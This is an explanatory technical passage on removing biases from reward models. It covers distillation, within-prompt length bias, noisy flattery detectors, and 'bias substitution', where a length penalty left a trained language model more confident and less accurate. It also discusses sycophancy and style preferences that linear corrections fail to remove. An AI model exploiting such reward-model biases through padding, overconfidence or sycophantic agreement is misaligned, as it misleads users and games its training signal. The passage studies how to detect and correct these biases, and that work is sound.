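*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* also measured how much debiasing is lost when a large text or image classifier is distilled into a small one. For each debiasing method, the researchers trained a large model and a small one directly, then distilled the large one into another small one. They tested each model on ordinary examples and on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a waterbird photographed on land. The shortcut gap is the difference between the two results.

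The table shows how far the distilled students were from their larger teachers, in points averaged over the datasets and types of network.

| Distillation | Ordinary examples | Examples where the shortcut fails | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| With data that weaken the shortcut | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| In steps, through intermediate sizes | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

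The gap in the last column should equal the difference between the other two columns, but it is slightly larger. The order of the remedies is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

Most of the loss seems to come from the student's size. Distilled small models differed much less from small models trained directly with the same debiasing method than from their teachers. The differences between the two kinds of small model were 1.4 points on ordinary examples, 0.7 on the harder ones and 2.2 in the shortcut gap. Distillation helped on ordinary examples and made almost no difference on the harder ones, so the gap widened. Some students also got examples right that their teachers got wrong.

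Debiasing transferred best between models of similar size. When the smallest student was trained the ordinary way, using a larger teacher widened the shortcut gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. A same-sized copy of a reward model should therefore lose less of the debiasing than these averages suggest. When compressing the model, a developer can keep the debiasing term in the loss and include many training examples where the bias gives the wrong answer.

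### Dependence that the penalty doesn't measure

A covariance penalty can miss curved relationships between the score and the attribute, as well as differences in the spread of scores, so it helps to plot both the average score and the spread against the attribute. The developer should do this separately for each prompt that has enough answers, because pooling prompts can hide a bias completely.

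For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 3 and 4, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 2.5 and 3.5. Within each prompt, the longer answer scores one point higher. Across all four answers, the covariance between length and score is zero, because the second prompt's answers are longer and score lower on average. A language model trained on these scores would still learn to write longer answers, because training compares answers within each prompt.

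Real reward models can appear unbiased when prompts are pooled but still be biased within prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested the fitted length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. Across pooled prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. Using one model's corrected scores to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

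The correlation can also mislead by rising when a correction has reduced the bias. Fein and colleagues removed a length signal from a newer reward model that unfairly penalised padded answers in mathematics. This reduced the unfair penalty, but on a broader benchmark the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.267 to 0.305. A developer looking only at that figure would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse. To check whether it had, the developer would need to compare scores for matched answers of equal quality but different lengths.

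Sometimes the measurement of the attribute is itself wrong. When a classifier estimates flattery or attractiveness, training can remove the dependence on the estimate while leaving much of the dependence on the real thing. Return to the original score f = Q + 0.5A, with quality Q and flattery A unrelated and both with a variance of 1. The detector reports Â = A + E, where E is an unrelated error with a variance of 0.5. The closest scores to f that have no covariance with the detector's output are

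g = f − ⅓Â = Q + 0.17A − 0.33E.

A third of the flattery bonus remains. The score now also depends on the detector's errors, so a polite answer that the detector mistakes for flattery loses points. The remaining bonus and the new error cancel out in Cov(g, Â), which is therefore zero, so a test with the same detector would make the bias appear to be gone.

A second detector whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would show a covariance of 0.17. If the two detectors' errors had a covariance of 0.25, half the variance of E, the second detector would show only 0.08. The test detector should therefore differ from the training detector as much as possible, with different labels and a different underlying model. Having people label a few hundred answers is also worthwhile. Similarly, if a language model wrote the counterfactual pairs for training, people or another language model should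 write the pairs for testing.

### When another bias grows

Even after the developer has removed the preference for long answers and confirmed it with good tests, a language model trained on the new scores may exploit something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers used a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters to train the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They tested three values of λ with four random seeds each, and each run lasted 600 steps.

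| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the language model became more confident and less accurate. Its tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers' explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other possible causes of the lost accuracy. For example,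 shorter answers may have given the language model less text in which to work out the facts.

The reward model stayed frozen throughout, so its bias toward confidence did not grow. A distillation term would not have prevented this result, because it is meant to preserve everything in the old scores, including other biases, except the one being removed.

A formula from the paper shows why the outcome depends on the language model. Let β again be the strength with which training favours high-scoring answers. If the attributes are normally distributed with a variance of 1, removing a bonus of one point per standard deviation of length changes the average of any other attribute by

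−β × (its correlation with length in the language model's original answers).

With β = 2, average quality falls by one standard deviation if the correlation between length and quality is 0.5, and rises by the same amount if the correlation is −0.5. The same reward model can therefore help one language model and harm another. The researchers use this to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even with perfect labels. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

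Their formal definition is broader than the name suggests, since it counts any change in another unwanted attribute, including a decrease. By the formula, penalising length increases only attributes that correlate with shorter answers, which may include sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict. Other readers had judged these people to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it didn't do so measurably in the training experiment.

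Guessing which other attributes will move is hard. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how fine-tuning language models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies affected the others. The best outside entry reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, or 0.28 if its blank predictions count as zero, when the highest possible score was 0.85. Closely related traits are also worth checking. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when students were trained on the outputs of teachers with a favourite colour, a related colour sometimes gained more than the teacher's favourite.

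The developer can look for substitution during the performance checks that compare the top-ranked answers under the old and new scores, and small language models trained on each. To detect it, these checks should use at least two different language models and track length, confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy. Finding no substitution in the measured attributes doesn't rule it out in others.

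### Simple and entangled biases

How hard a bias is to remove depends partly on how the model represents it. Fein and colleagues studied five reward models, four of them among the best available. For each bias, they took pairs of answers with and without the attribute that triggers it and computed the average difference between the model's final internal representations of the two. They then removed the component along this average difference from the representation of every answer. They call a bias simple if this removes it without much harm, and complex if it doesn't.

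Length and uncertainty were simple by this standard, and position mostly was. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the correction reduced this drop in all five models. Position bias, a preference for options in certain places in a list, fell significantly in three of them. The corrections had little effect on general accuracy, which averaged 70.1% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 before any correction and 69.3% with all three together. The length correction also passed the within-prompt test that the fitted curve had failed. On the general requests, the average absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

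Even a simple correction can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model could identify the correct answer. For one model, fully removing the confidence directions improved the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, whose preference for confidence was already tied to correctness, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged.

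Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A test for sycophancy should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong, since a model that always disagrees would get a perfect score if every user were wrong.

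All five models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. This could matter a lot in RLHF if the reward model favours the style of the language model being trained.

Fein and colleagues tried only linear corrections, so these results don't show that sycophancy and style are impossible to correct. Retraining the network with a penalty on matched answers might work better. But a developer who uses a linear method on an entangled bias should expect either a large residual bias or a loss of useful judgement.

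### When the attribute remains inside the network

A score can ignore an attribute that the network still represents. Suppose a reward model's final representation, h, contains one number for quality and one for length, and the reward head gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. Setting the length weight to 0 removes length from the score, but the length is still in h.

Methods that edit activations may do no more than this. Fein and colleagues subtract the bias direction from the final representation. If p is a unit vector in that direction and the reward head is linear, then

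w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h.

The left side is the score from the edited representation, and the right side is the score from the unedited representation with a new head. The two methods give identical scores, and both leave the earlier layers unchanged. SteerRM intervenes earlier in the network, but the bias still returns when the model runs without the intervention.

Retraining every layer doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone either. The network can keep its old bonus for length and add an equal penalty for the number of paragraphs. The two cancel out as long as longer answers have more paragraphs, but an answer written as one very long paragraph still gets the bonus. Mendelson and Belinkov reported in 2021 that methods for debiasing language-understanding models made the bias easier to extract from the models' internal representations.

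If the reward model stays frozen and its scores pass the tests on new kinds of text, the information about the bias that remains inside it does little harm. That information matters more if someone reuses the representation for another task, copies it into a smaller model or fine-tunes the reward model on new preferences. In the example with two numbers, suppose the debiased model gives two answers the same score and raters prefer the one that is a standard deviation longer. One step of Bradley-Terry training on this pair raises the length weight from 0 to half the step size. If the network no longer represented length, its earlier layers would first have to learn to compute it again.

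A probe, a simple model trained to predict the attribute from h, can show whether h still contains information about the attribute, even when the model's output doesn't reveal it. For example, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict motivated reasoning in language models before the models had written any reasoning, including in cases where the written reasoning didn't easily reveal it. But a successful probe on a reward model shows only that the attribute can be predicted from h, not that the score uses it.

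A more direct test is to fine-tune a copy of the debiased model on a small set of ordinary preference pairs, without the debiasing term, and measure the bias about every hundred pairs. Training a second copy on pairs in which the preferred answer is longer exactly half the time helps to show whether the new labels are causing the bias to return. If the bias returns quickly in either copy, anyone who fine-tunes the model later should keep the debiasing term in the loss and test for the bias afterwards.
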